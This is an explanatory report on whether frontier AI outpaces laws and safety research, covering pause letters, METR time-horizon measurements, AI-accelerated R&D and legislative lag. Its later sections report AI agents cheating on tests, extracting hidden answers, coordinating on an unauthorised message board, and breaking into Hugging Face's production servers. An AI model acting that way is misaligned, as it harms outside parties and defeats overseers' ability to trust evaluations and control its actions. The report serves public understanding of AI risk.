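# Whether AI development outpaces society's readiness, and what a change of course would require

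## The question and the terms used in it

The debate over the pace of artificial intelligence (AI) is about the claim that the most capable systems are improving faster than laws, institutions and safety research can adjust. A few companies, most of them American or Chinese, build these systems. Since 2023, scientists, public figures and eventually the companies' own employees have called for slower or different development. According to the science magazine Nautilus, the US and Chinese governments have so far refused to slow AI through regulation.

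People with different stakes make the claim. Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates wrote in a memo that AI is developing faster than governments and society are preparing for its consequences, according to UNN's *Bill Gates warned about the risks of the rapid development*. The political analyst Ian Bremmer, in *How AI is changing what it means to be human*, extends the worry to schools and families. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, has more to lose from a slowdown than either of them. In an essay summarised in The National's *An AI slowdown could be exactly what businesses need* (2026), he wrote that capabilities are outrunning our ability to understand, align and control them. Aligning a system means making it pursue the goals its developers intended.

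The question involves two separate claims. The first is factual: that readiness, meaning the ability of institutions, safety methods and the public to handle a capability when it arrives, is falling behind AI development. The second is practical: that some feasible measure would narrow the gap. The case for slowing down needs both, and a person can accept the first while doubting the second. Gates himself concedes that coordinating action worldwide would be difficult.

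Some people also doubt the factual proposition, arguing that most firms are far from making full use of the AI tools they already own. The Irish Times' *We have to manage the AI revolution* (2026) collects some of their evidence: AI has increased the supply of new apps without a matching rise in their use, and the International Labour Organisation puts only 3.3 per cent of global employment in the category most exposed to generative AI. The National cites research from the Federal Reserve Bank of St Louis in which generative AI accounted for 5.7 per cent of working hours by August 2025.

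Those figures are a reason to expect slower disruption of jobs than the most dramatic forecasts imply. They are much weaker evidence about harms that don't require wide adoption. In July 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, disclosed that two of its models had escaped an isolated test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that one of the two was an unreleased research prototype. That model did damage without any customer adopting it. The size of the gap therefore depends a good deal on the capability and the institution in question.

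### Frontier models, compute and self-improvement

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. "General-purpose" means that the same system can write software, summarise a contract and work on a mathematics problem. Which models qualify changes as the technology advances. OpenAI's GPT-4 was a frontier model in early 2023, and by the autumn of 2026 the company's GPT-6 Astra had taken its place.

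Developers train such a model by adjusting its parameters, a vast set of internal numbers, until it performs well on the data and tasks they give it. Running the finished model to answer a question is called inference. Training and inference both need compute, meaning chips and the processing done on them. Researchers measure training compute in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation such as a multiplication.

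Many proposals to slow AI rely on the physical scale of training. William Fithian, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, told Nautilus that training GPT-6 Astra probably took four to six months on more than 100,000 chips, at a site larger than Central Park. This is his estimate, not a company figure, but even a much smaller industrial project would be hard to disguise.

Stopping training would not require stopping inference. Rodriguez (2026) points out in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* that developers could stop building anything more powerful tomorrow and people could still use ChatGPT or Claude exactly as they do today.

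In recursive self-improvement, AI systems help build more capable AI systems. It is full when no human takes part. The partial form already exists. Anthropic said in June 2026 that its Claude models were writing the large majority of the code merged into the company's codebase, as Nolan reported. According to Rodriguez, one of Anthropic's co-founders thinks the full form could come as early as 2027.

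The present debate is urgent because AI could speed up AI research. Each generation of models might then arrive sooner than the last, while nothing comparable speeds up parliaments, courts or treaty negotiations. The strength of this effect is uncertain, and even the people who fear it most say it is hard to predict.

Superintelligence is AI that outperforms the best human experts at virtually every task. No such system exists, and definitions of it differ slightly. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* describes systems that significantly outperform all humans on "essentially all cognitive tasks", whereas Hardin (2026), in the press release for the same campaign, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, writes "most cognitive tasks". Anyone drafting a law would have to choose between them, because a system could plausibly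 meet the "most" threshold years before the "essentially all" threshold.

### The pacing problem and Collingridge's dilemma

The complaint that law trails technology is much older than ChatGPT. Marchant, Allenby and Herkert (2011), in *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight*, gave it the name "the pacing problem" in their book's subtitle. Gary Marchant's own chapter, *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law* (2011), describes technologies that keep accelerating while legislatures sit in gridlock, regulations ossify and courts move slowly. He draws two consequences: obsolete rules govern some problems, and no meaningful oversight reaches others. (The vocabulary is unlucky. The "pacing problem" is the lag itself, while "pacing", in the AI debate, is one proposed cure for it.)

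*An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) applies the idea to AI, citing scholars who observed that generative AI spread faster than policy and that many of its risks became apparent only once the systems were widely used. *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (2026), a paper on robots that run on general-purpose models, tries to make the lag measurable. It divides the lag into observational, institutional and distributive parts, and proposes indicators such as how late reports arrive and how long institutions take to respond. The proposal has not yet been tested, and the paper acknowledges that direct evidence on the deployment of such robots is still limited.

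The pacing problem alone cannot prove that a change of course is needed. If law lags behind every new technology, a lag behind AI is to be expected, and societies have muddled through many such lags. Those who want a change of course have to show that this lag is longer than usual, or that the damage done in the meantime would be harder to repair.

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, identified a different difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). In a technology's early stages people can control it, but they know too little about its harmful consequences to justify doing so. Yet "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that people and institutions adjust their behaviour around the technology,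 and groups form with an interest in keeping it. AI already shows signs of this. The National notes that the prospects of the leading laboratories are closely linked to the US stock market and underpin vast spending on infrastructure.

A quicker legislature would ease the pacing problem, which is about speed, but it would still face Collingridge's dilemma, because laws passed early are passed with limited knowledge of a technology's effects. This difference matters for every proposal to buy time. A halt in training, for example, would let people learn what existing models do to schools, labour markets and computer security. But businesses would go on building their operations around those models, and nobody would learn directly what models not yet trained might do.

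Collingridge proposed ways to manage the dilemma, but Genus and Stirling complain that scholars cite the dilemma constantly and neglect his remedies. These include keeping options open, making a technology's performance less sensitive to error, and managing entrenchment before it becomes hard to reverse. He preferred systems of many small units to dependence on a few very large ones with specialised, capital-intensive infrastructure. Frontier AI, with its giant data centres, looks like the kind of system he warned against. But this concentration may also make it easier to halt, because a handful of governments could control the supply of the necessary chips.

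### Five options

Public debate tends to reduce the choices to accelerating or decelerating, a view that *Which side of the AI safety community are you in* calls oversimplified. There are at least five options, and "changing tracks" can serve as an everyday phrase for all of them.

**Pacing** means slowing capability gains enough for safety research and independent evaluation to catch up, without stopping development. Amodei proposed it in his September 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. A second essay, which the blogger thezvi reviewed in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, adds principles for legislation. News coverage sometimes confuses pacing with slower releases. Gibson (2026), in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*, described the essay as a call for companies to slow their *rollout* of powerful tools. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens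 to Chinese AI?* distinguishes the two. It counts limiting a company's compute, or its use of AI to automate research, as pacing, but not holding back a finished model for longer tests, because capabilities keep growing inside the company.

A **pause** is a temporary stop to training more capable models. In October 2026 more than two dozen researchers published a plan for a "hardwired" pause of about ten years, and two of them discussed it with Nautilus. Manufacturers would stop making chips that can train frontier models and instead make chips that can only run existing ones. The plan assumes that the United States and China would each want to pause if they could confirm that the other was pausing too.

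**Prohibition** makes developing a given kind of system illegal until stated conditions hold, rather than until a set date, as in the 2025 statement on superintelligence described below.

**Redirection** changes what developers build. For example, in *Engineering the future*, a chapter of *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre proposes preventing the development of superintelligence and uncontrollable artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches people in all areas). Developers would instead build many other forms of AI that remain tools under human control.

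**Faster preparation**, unlike the other options, leaves developers free to go at full speed and tries to get everyone else ready sooner. Gates takes this approach in his memo, where he wants new institutions to coordinate policy on security, employment, education, taxation and healthcare.

The options can be combined. For example, Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, wants to delay superintelligence until 2040 so that the world is ready for it.

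### Three public statements

Three open letters mark the stages of the public debate, and readers often confuse what they asked for.

*Pause Giant AI Experiments*, dated 22 March 2023, comes from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from technology. The signatories asked all AI laboratories to immediately stop training any system more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted a public, verifiable pause that included all key actors, and a government moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. According to The Decoder, the signatories included Elon Musk, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The institute's page now shows 31,810 signatures.

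People forget that the letter proposed more than a six-month pause. Laboratories and outside experts would spend the pause writing shared safety protocols. Research would shift towards making existing systems more accurate, interpretable and robust. Policymakers would create regulators dedicated to AI, track large pools of compute, establish liability for harm and fund safety research. The letter therefore combined a pause with redirection and faster preparation, and six months looks very short for all of that.

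The same institute released its statement on superintelligence on 22 October 2025 (Bloomberg, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). The signatories called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and firm public support. Unlike the 2023 pause, this prohibition would have no fixed end date. The statement names no body to judge whether either condition has been met. Russell, who signed again, said, "This is not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense." He called it a proposal to require adequate safety measures. His description fits the conditions, but the statement still calls for a "prohibition".

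The coalition was unusually broad. Hardin lists Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton alongside the conservative broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, the retired admiral Mike Mullen, and Prince Harry and Meghan. The Future of Life Institute reports 71,390 signatures on the statement's own page, including 5,000 from a parallel petition, but 134,015 in its list of open letters. The smaller count may be older.

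The institute released a poll alongside the statement. In the poll, 64 per cent of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and 5 per cent supported the status quo of unregulated development. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, concluded from the 5 per cent figure that 95 per cent of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". This does not follow, because a person can want both regulation and a race, so the relevant figure is the 64 per cent.

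*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) appeared on 28 July 2026 with 1,134 signatories, according to Stan (2026) in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*. The number later reached 1,386, all employees of frontier AI companies. They include Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Google DeepMind's co-founder Shane Legg, Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao and Ilya Sutskever, who heads Safe Superintelligence. Deseret News noted that at least a quarter signed anonymously.

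The statement calls on the US government to back international work on technical and governance tools with which the world could "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Its concern is recursive self-improvement. It says that society "may need the option to buy time" but lacks the means today, and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. The request is narrow, as the statement sets no date or threshold and does not demand that anyone slow down now.

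Nolan correctly describes the request as one for tools in case a slowdown becomes necessary. He quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories and said that "they don't want a pause". Many readers missed this, and the commentary in Deseret News summed up the request as a call to slow development until humans can ensure control. Some signatories plainly do want more than tools. Leo Gao of OpenAI added a personal comment that "we must coordinate to slow down the race", while Sutskever warned in his that "a bad implementation can make things worse". The text had to be modest for both men to sign it, so the number of signatories is good evidence of worry inside the companies but weak evidence of support for any particular slowdown.

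Within seven weeks, two of the most senior signatories had gone further. On 11 September, Cawley (2026) reported in *'No one is prepared for the consequences'* that OpenAI's chief scientist said AI development needs to slow down. Amodei published his call for pacing the next day.

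## How fast AI advances and how fast institutions respond

The best-known measure of AI's speed comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier models. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do a set of tasks, times them, and gives the same tasks to AI models. For each model, it fits a curve relating the chance of success to the time a person needs. The model's 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50 per cent.

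METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a two-hour horizon refers to the difficulty of the tasks a model can complete. People often misread it as the time a model can work alone, but models are typically several times faster than people at the tasks they complete. The chance of success also varies among two-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

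METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR re-measured 14 models on a larger set of tasks (METR, 2026). GPT-4, from 2023, had a horizon of under four minutes, Claude 3.7 Sonnet one hour, and Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025, five hours and twenty minutes. The doubling time is 196 days when measured from 2019, 131 days from 2023 and 89 days from 2024. Even people who follow these figures closely have guessed too low. *i underestimated ai capabilities again* gave a forecast of 24 hours by the end of 2026, and about a month after that forecast METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at roughly half that, 12 hours.

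The trend is more reliable than the individual horizon estimates. METR's January revision raised its estimate of GPT-5's horizon from 138 to 214 minutes, although the model had not changed. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and used estimates for the others. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) carried the uncertainty in the human times through the whole calculation. The doubling times changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation, but a plausible systematic error in the human times could raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time could also change if METR gave harder tasks to stronger professionals, a possible bias that remains untested.

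By the spring of 2026, the best models were also becoming too capable for the test to measure reliably. When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and caught it cheating more often than any public model it had run on the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The model's measured time horizon depended heavily on how METR counted such attempts.

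METR has since rebuilt the test, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented the new results in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, and some capabilities are still growing exponentially. Models do worse on tasks that require judgment. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. But models are improving on such tasks too, from clearly below the bar a year earlier to "borderline above the bar" for the newest ones.

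The Epoch Capabilities Index, a second measure of AI progress, combines results from many benchmarks (standard tests for AI) into one score, so it remains useful when a single test becomes too easy. Epoch AI, the research institute behind the index, estimates that the best score has grown by 14 points a year since late 2024, and OpenAI's internal version shows growth of 16.4 points a year since August 2025, as reported in iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the technology writer Ramez Naam, gives a rule of thumb that about five points correspond to one doubling of METR's time horizon at 80 per cent success. Fourteen points a year would then mean a doubling every 4.3 months. This agrees with METR's estimate partly because the rule is derived from the models METR tested, but four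 months is a fair working figure for well-specified software tasks.

### Is AI speeding up AI research?

Legislatures would struggle to keep up even if the doubling time held steady at four months. If AI also shortens the doubling time, society has less time to prepare than estimates based on a steady rate suggest.

The most direct claim comes from Anthropic, which said in September 2026 that Claude "led" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* cites an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, in which Claude leads the research by mid-2027 and does nearly all of it by the end of that year. Half a year of self-rated data is weak evidence for that forecast.

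Leading more of the work is different from speeding it up, and Anthropic was at first more cautious about speed. In its public risk report that August, the company found no sustained twofold acceleration, writing that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, in which the central estimate was just below two and Anthropic conceded that the overall speedup might plausibly have passed two.

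Staff from METR, an outside organisation, worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined data on unreleased models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index showed that the growth rate had risen by a factor of 1.9, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current speed-up.

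It is hard to judge how far to believe this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that publishing what drives the speed-up would give other developers a roadmap. The reason is respectable, but the redactions mean that everyone else has to rely on METR's assessment.

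Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists METR's own caveats that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look faster by comparison. METR also gave little weight to informal polls in which Anthropic staff said they worked up to 12 times faster. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that the estimate falls to 1.4 times when METR includes models from all developers. Naam thinks Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals, and cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration.

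thezvi answers that public models are the wrong place to look. On public data alone, he concedes, one can argue that the pace barely changed apart from a single jump at Mythos, but the unreleased models make that reading untenable. This would also explain why Epoch's index shows nothing dramatic. Outsiders cannot settle the point while the data stay inside the companies.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that in October the company's agents (AI systems that carry out multi-step work on their own) completed 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13 to 35 per cent. The agents succeeded in 79 per cent of attempts to monitor a training run, but in only 25 per cent of attempts to write the code that serves models to users. The researchers OpenAI consulted still credit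 people with most of the key ideas behind its latest models.

### When a speed-up would feed itself

A doubled pace could be a one-off lift, or the start of something that keeps accelerating. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out what separates the two. Their model follows a loop. Better algorithms raise the capability of AI systems, and more capable systems help researchers find better algorithms. Economists describe the strength of each link by an elasticity, the percentage change in an output that follows from a 1 per cent change in an input. Acceleration sustains itself when

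*a* + (*b* × *c*) > 1

Here *a* is the effect of existing algorithms on the discovery of new ones, *b* the effect of AI capability on that discovery, and *c* the effect of better algorithms on capability. In most industries *a* is well below one, because people find the easy ideas first and each further improvement takes more work. AI adds the second term. If the total exceeds one, the growth rate keeps rising even with a fixed number of researchers and chips. If the total is below one, growth slows unless the number of researchers or the amount of compute keeps growing.

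Using the Epoch index, Cunningham and colleagues calculate that each extra point of capability must raise research productivity by about 15 per cent to reach the threshold. They roughly estimate the actual return at 9 per cent, based on the gains that AI engineers report. Over ten points, 9 per cent compounds to a 2.4-fold gain and 15 per cent to a fourfold one, so the shortfall is substantial. But the return has been rising, and the researchers do not rule out crossing the threshold in the near future.

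METR's finding two months later fits with this. A company can double its pace with AI assistance and still be below the threshold, in which case diminishing returns gradually use up the gain. Cunningham and colleagues name several bottlenecks that could keep a company there, including human judgment, compute for experiments, and data. METR saw no evidence at Anthropic of a serious limit on algorithms, compute or data in the next 12 months, but its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the work and it is not confident in the conclusion. Judgment looks like the most likely bottleneck, given how badly models did at designing evaluations.

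The episode also shows how slowly outsiders learn of such changes. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models of 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Although Anthropic had invited the review, METR published that judgment on 5 November, sixteen weeks later, which is nearly a full doubling time.

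### How long laws take

In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei focuses on this mismatch and compares AI policy to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a day to say hello. He grants that legislatures are often slow for good reasons, since governments hold grave powers. He also invokes Collingridge's dilemma to defend his company's earlier restraint. In 2023 and 2024, he writes, nobody knew what form the dangers would take, so Anthropic asked only that developers be transparent by publishing their safety procedures and reporting serious incidents. He now thinks that the risks are plain, that current policy is at least a year behind, and that governments should be able to block the release of a dangerous model, much as aviation regulators can ground an aircraft.

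Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* described Dario Amodei's ideas as going far beyond anything under serious consideration in Washington, and predicted that critics would accuse him of trying to lock in Anthropic's lead. That suspicion is a reason to question his remedy more than his premise that laws lag behind AI, because anyone can check when laws were passed.

The European Union started earliest. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, nineteen months before ChatGPT appeared, and wrote it mainly around particular uses of AI, such as screening job applicants. Legislators had to add duties for general-purpose models while negotiating the text. The Act entered into force in August 2024, and those duties applied from August 2025. The Commission gained the power to enforce them against developers in August 2026, 63 months after it proposed the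 Act. Most duties for high-risk uses, which were the core of the original proposal, were also due in August 2026. The EU postponed them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, because the technical standards that companies would follow were not ready.

American states have moved faster with shorter laws. California's SB 53 became law in September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and the governor signed it that December. It takes effect in January 2027, about 19 months after the legislature's vote. Amodei dates the Illinois law, SB 315, to early 2026. He describes all three as transparency laws, which is part of why they could move quickly, and considers them insufficient.

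A crisis can speed up legislation, though not reliably. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act on corporate accounting became law in July 2002, eight months after the energy company Enron filed for bankruptcy. The Dodd-Frank Act on financial regulation became law in July 2010, 22 months after the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed. Much of the work was still left to regulators, who did not approve the Volcker rule, Dodd-Frank's limit on speculative trading by banks, until December 2013.

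Suppose a law takes 24 months from first draft to first effect, which is close to the Dodd-Frank figure and well below the European one. If time horizons double every four months, they would double six times in that period, a 64-fold increase. If the best models could manage 12-hour tasks when drafting began, they would be able to manage 768-hour tasks, or about 19 working weeks, when the law first took effect. The result is very sensitive to the doubling time, as the table shows.

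| Doubling time | Basis | Growth of the time horizon in 24 months |
|---|---|---|
| 196 days | METR's trend since 2019 | about 13-fold |
| 131 days | METR's trend since 2023 | about 48-fold |
| 4 months | Working figure | 64-fold |
| 89 days | METR's trend since 2024 | about 300-fold |

The AI Act left exactly 24 months between its entry into force and the start of enforcement against general-purpose models. METR's January comparison, run on its current infrastructure, gives GPT-4o, released in spring 2024, a time horizon of about six minutes. By May 2026 the best models had reached around 16 hours, where the test stops being reliable. That 160-fold increase overstates the growth, because GPT-4o was not the best model at these tasks in summer 2024, but 64-fold growth is plausible.

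Advances in AI don't make all laws outdated equally fast. A rule that names a particular capability or test becomes outdated as quickly as the models change, while a duty to report serious incidents does so much more slowly.

Amodei warns that slow institutions could also hold back benefits in fields that AI will accelerate. A new drug typically spends seven to eight years in the regulatory pipeline, he writes, and a surge of AI-designed candidates could create a backlog. Such delays would do little to reduce the risks of AI itself.

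### Why a longer task is not a larger effect on society

METR gives several reasons why a 64-fold longer horizon does not mean 64 times the effect on jobs, schools or anything else. Its figures for how long tasks take humans come from skilled people who are new to the project, and an employee who knows the code can be much quicker. Its tasks come almost entirely from software, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) covers other areas, such as self-driving and computer use, and reports similar exponential trends but very different absolute horizons. Most jobs also involve other people and goals that no program can score, and models do noticeably worse when a person judges the whole result than when an automatic test scores it.

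Naam estimates the gap using data that OpenAI and Google released about their own staff's work. He calculates that models reach 80 per cent success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure already includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or unsolvable requests. Extrapolating from METR's chart gives task lengths 33 and 41 times greater, respectively. The task length Naam calculates for OpenAI also grew much more slowly between June and October than the chart would predict.

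This is the best evidence that the headline trend exaggerates what AI does in ordinary work. Its weakness, which OpenAI acknowledges in its own figures, according to iXBT, is that staff may give models different tasks as the models improve. If people pass on harder work each month, success rates at a given task length will understate progress. Naam's numbers also describe what a model does reliably. A company or an attacker that can easily check the results may get a good deal of use from a system that fails half the time.

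Outside the AI companies, change looks even slower. In the US Census Bureau's regular survey of businesses, about 18 per cent of firms reported using AI at the end of 2025. The Bureau had broadened its question to cover use in any business function, and the earlier, narrower question had given a figure of around 10 per cent. Under both questions, a firm counts as a user however little it uses AI.

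AI may already be reducing employment among young workers in some occupations. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), a study of payroll records by the Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the most AI-exposed occupations had fallen by 13 per cent relative to less exposed work since late 2022, while employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady. Because the study is observational, other changes in hiring could explain part of the gap. In autumn 2025, the Budget Lab at Yale found no discernible disruption to the American labour market as a whole since ChatGPT's release. Both findings can be true, because young workers in a few occupations are a small part of the workforce.

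Direct measures of readiness are poor. The Government AI Readiness Index, by the consultancy Oxford Insights, mostly assesses how well governments could use AI in public services. The United States ranked first among 188 governments in the 2024 edition, despite having no comprehensive federal law on AI. A high rank is therefore little evidence that a country could cope with a dangerous model. Surveys measure confidence rather than readiness. In a Pew Research Center study published in April 2025, 62 per cent of American adults and 53 per cent of AI experts had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively.

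### The argument that slow diffusion gives societies time

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists then both at Princeton, argue that even very fast progress in AI methods need not speed up their adoption. They distinguish inventing methods from building useful products, and both from the long process in which organisations rearrange themselves around those products. They compare AI to electricity. Factory owners gained little by replacing a steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came decades later, after they had redesigned their buildings and retrained their workers around the new source of power.

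Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to be adopted most slowly where mistakes do the most harm. A benchmark cannot show a hospital or a bank that a system is safe, so they have to build up experience with it at a pace set by patients, customers and regulators. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect the economic and social transformation to take decades, which would give governments time to observe harms and adjust. They noted estimates that generative AI assisted between 0.5 and 3.5 per cent of American working hours. The later St Louis Fed figure of 5.7 per cent is above that range but still too small to count as a transformation.

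The argument is convincing about employment and most of the economy. It predicts both the gap between benchmark horizons and real work and METR's finding on judgment. According to Newsroom America, Kapoor told MIT Technology Review that he was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks.

Slow adoption does much less to delay harms that need no customers, such as cyberattacks, which take only one capable system and one operator. Amodei writes that Mythos Preview "scrambled the global cybersecurity landscape". He has an interest in portraying his company's model as powerful, but his claim does not depend on how many offices had adopted it. The July break-in at Hugging Face did not depend on adoption either.

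AI use is spreading quickly inside the AI companies. iXBT reports that the work done by OpenAI's agents rose from half a working day per researcher per day to 5.7 working days, counting eight hours of continuous operation as one working day. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of agent work daily in October at list prices, 62 per cent more than in September. These firms employ the people best able to use the technology, and they do not have to wait for approval from bodies such as hospital boards. To speed up AI research, AI has to spread through only a handful of such firms.

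Narayanan and Kapoor reply that in cybersecurity, defenders can use the same tools as attackers, and that automated searches for software flaws have tended to help defenders, who can find and fix a flaw before the product ships. They would put most protection in the systems that attackers target, a form of resilience, rather than in the models themselves. This is plausible for a large software company with its own security team, but the defence then depends on diffusion too. A small hospital that needs three years to adopt an AI scheduling tool may need as long to replace the old software on its scanners, and attackers can use new models in the meantime.

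## Whether safety research and testing keep up

Passing laws faster would achieve little if nobody could tell legislators what a model can do or how to control its behavior. Readiness therefore also depends on four technical abilities: finding out what a model can do, shaping its goals, detecting misbehavior, and keeping the model secure.

The broadest expert view comes from *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which drew on guidance from over 100 experts, including nominees of more than 30 countries. It recommends no policies. It finds that technical safeguards are improving but still have significant limitations, and that evidence about risks arrives more slowly than the capabilities that create them. Yoshua Bengio, its chair, goes further in Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio*, saying that efforts to reduce the risks are lagging. The report covers evidence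 published before December 2025, so it predates the incidents of 2026.

### Tests that models outgrow

A benchmark saturates when many models score close to the maximum, so it no longer distinguishes between them. This is a particular problem in safety testing, where failing a test of, say, hacking skill is some evidence that a model is not yet dangerous. Once all the models pass, the test cannot show whether the newest one is slightly or much more capable than the last.

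METR's enlarged task suite lasted only from January to May 2026 before the best models outgrew it. Long tasks are scarce because timing a person on a single eight-hour task takes a full day of a skilled professional's work. Models will outgrow November's rebuilt suite too. If time horizons keep doubling every four months, a suite whose longest tasks are eight times the best model's time horizon will last a year.

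Longer tasks would not fix every problem with testing. Bengio and colleagues report that models more often distinguish tests from real use and find loopholes in the scoring, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. They also describe an "evaluation gap", meaning that test results do not reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in the real world. Red-teaming, in which people or automated systems attack a model as an adversary would, adapts better to a new model than a fixed benchmark does. But its results depend on who is on the team, how many rounds of attack they make and what access they have, so finding nothing does not show that the risk is low.

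In 2025 several companies could not rule out, from their own pre-release tests, that new models would help novices develop biological weapons. They released the models with extra safeguards, which was a sensible precaution.

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI also found that its pre-release tests had missed some failures. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that staff saw these failures during limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks. The company paused access, turned the failures into new tests, and then restored limited access. OpenAI takes this as support for releasing models gradually and learning from use, which is reasonable when the failures are small enough to learn from.

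### Agents that went beyond their instructions

The year's most serious known failure of behaviour, the July attack on Hugging Face, also began as a test. The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which a model must break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company's models had never solved 198 of those tasks. Unsolved tasks keep a benchmark useful as models improve, but in this case the failure also centred on them. Agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart set up an unauthorised message board, and 93 per cent of the tasks they discussed on it came from the unsolved 198.

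*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined what the agents did and how they reasoned. The three outside investigators were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. According to a summary by Greenblatt (2026), about 1,200 agents were involved, and within four hours they had developed a way of cheating that worked for the whole test. They then spent days needlessly trying to get the scorer to accept the cheats. OpenAI found that many agents already had the answer they needed but kept attacking Hugging Face because they wrongly believed the scorer would check how they had found it.

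Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one machine, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also got into systems belonging to a customer of the cloud company Modal Labs and to a user of another service. OpenAI says its own customers' data was unaffected.

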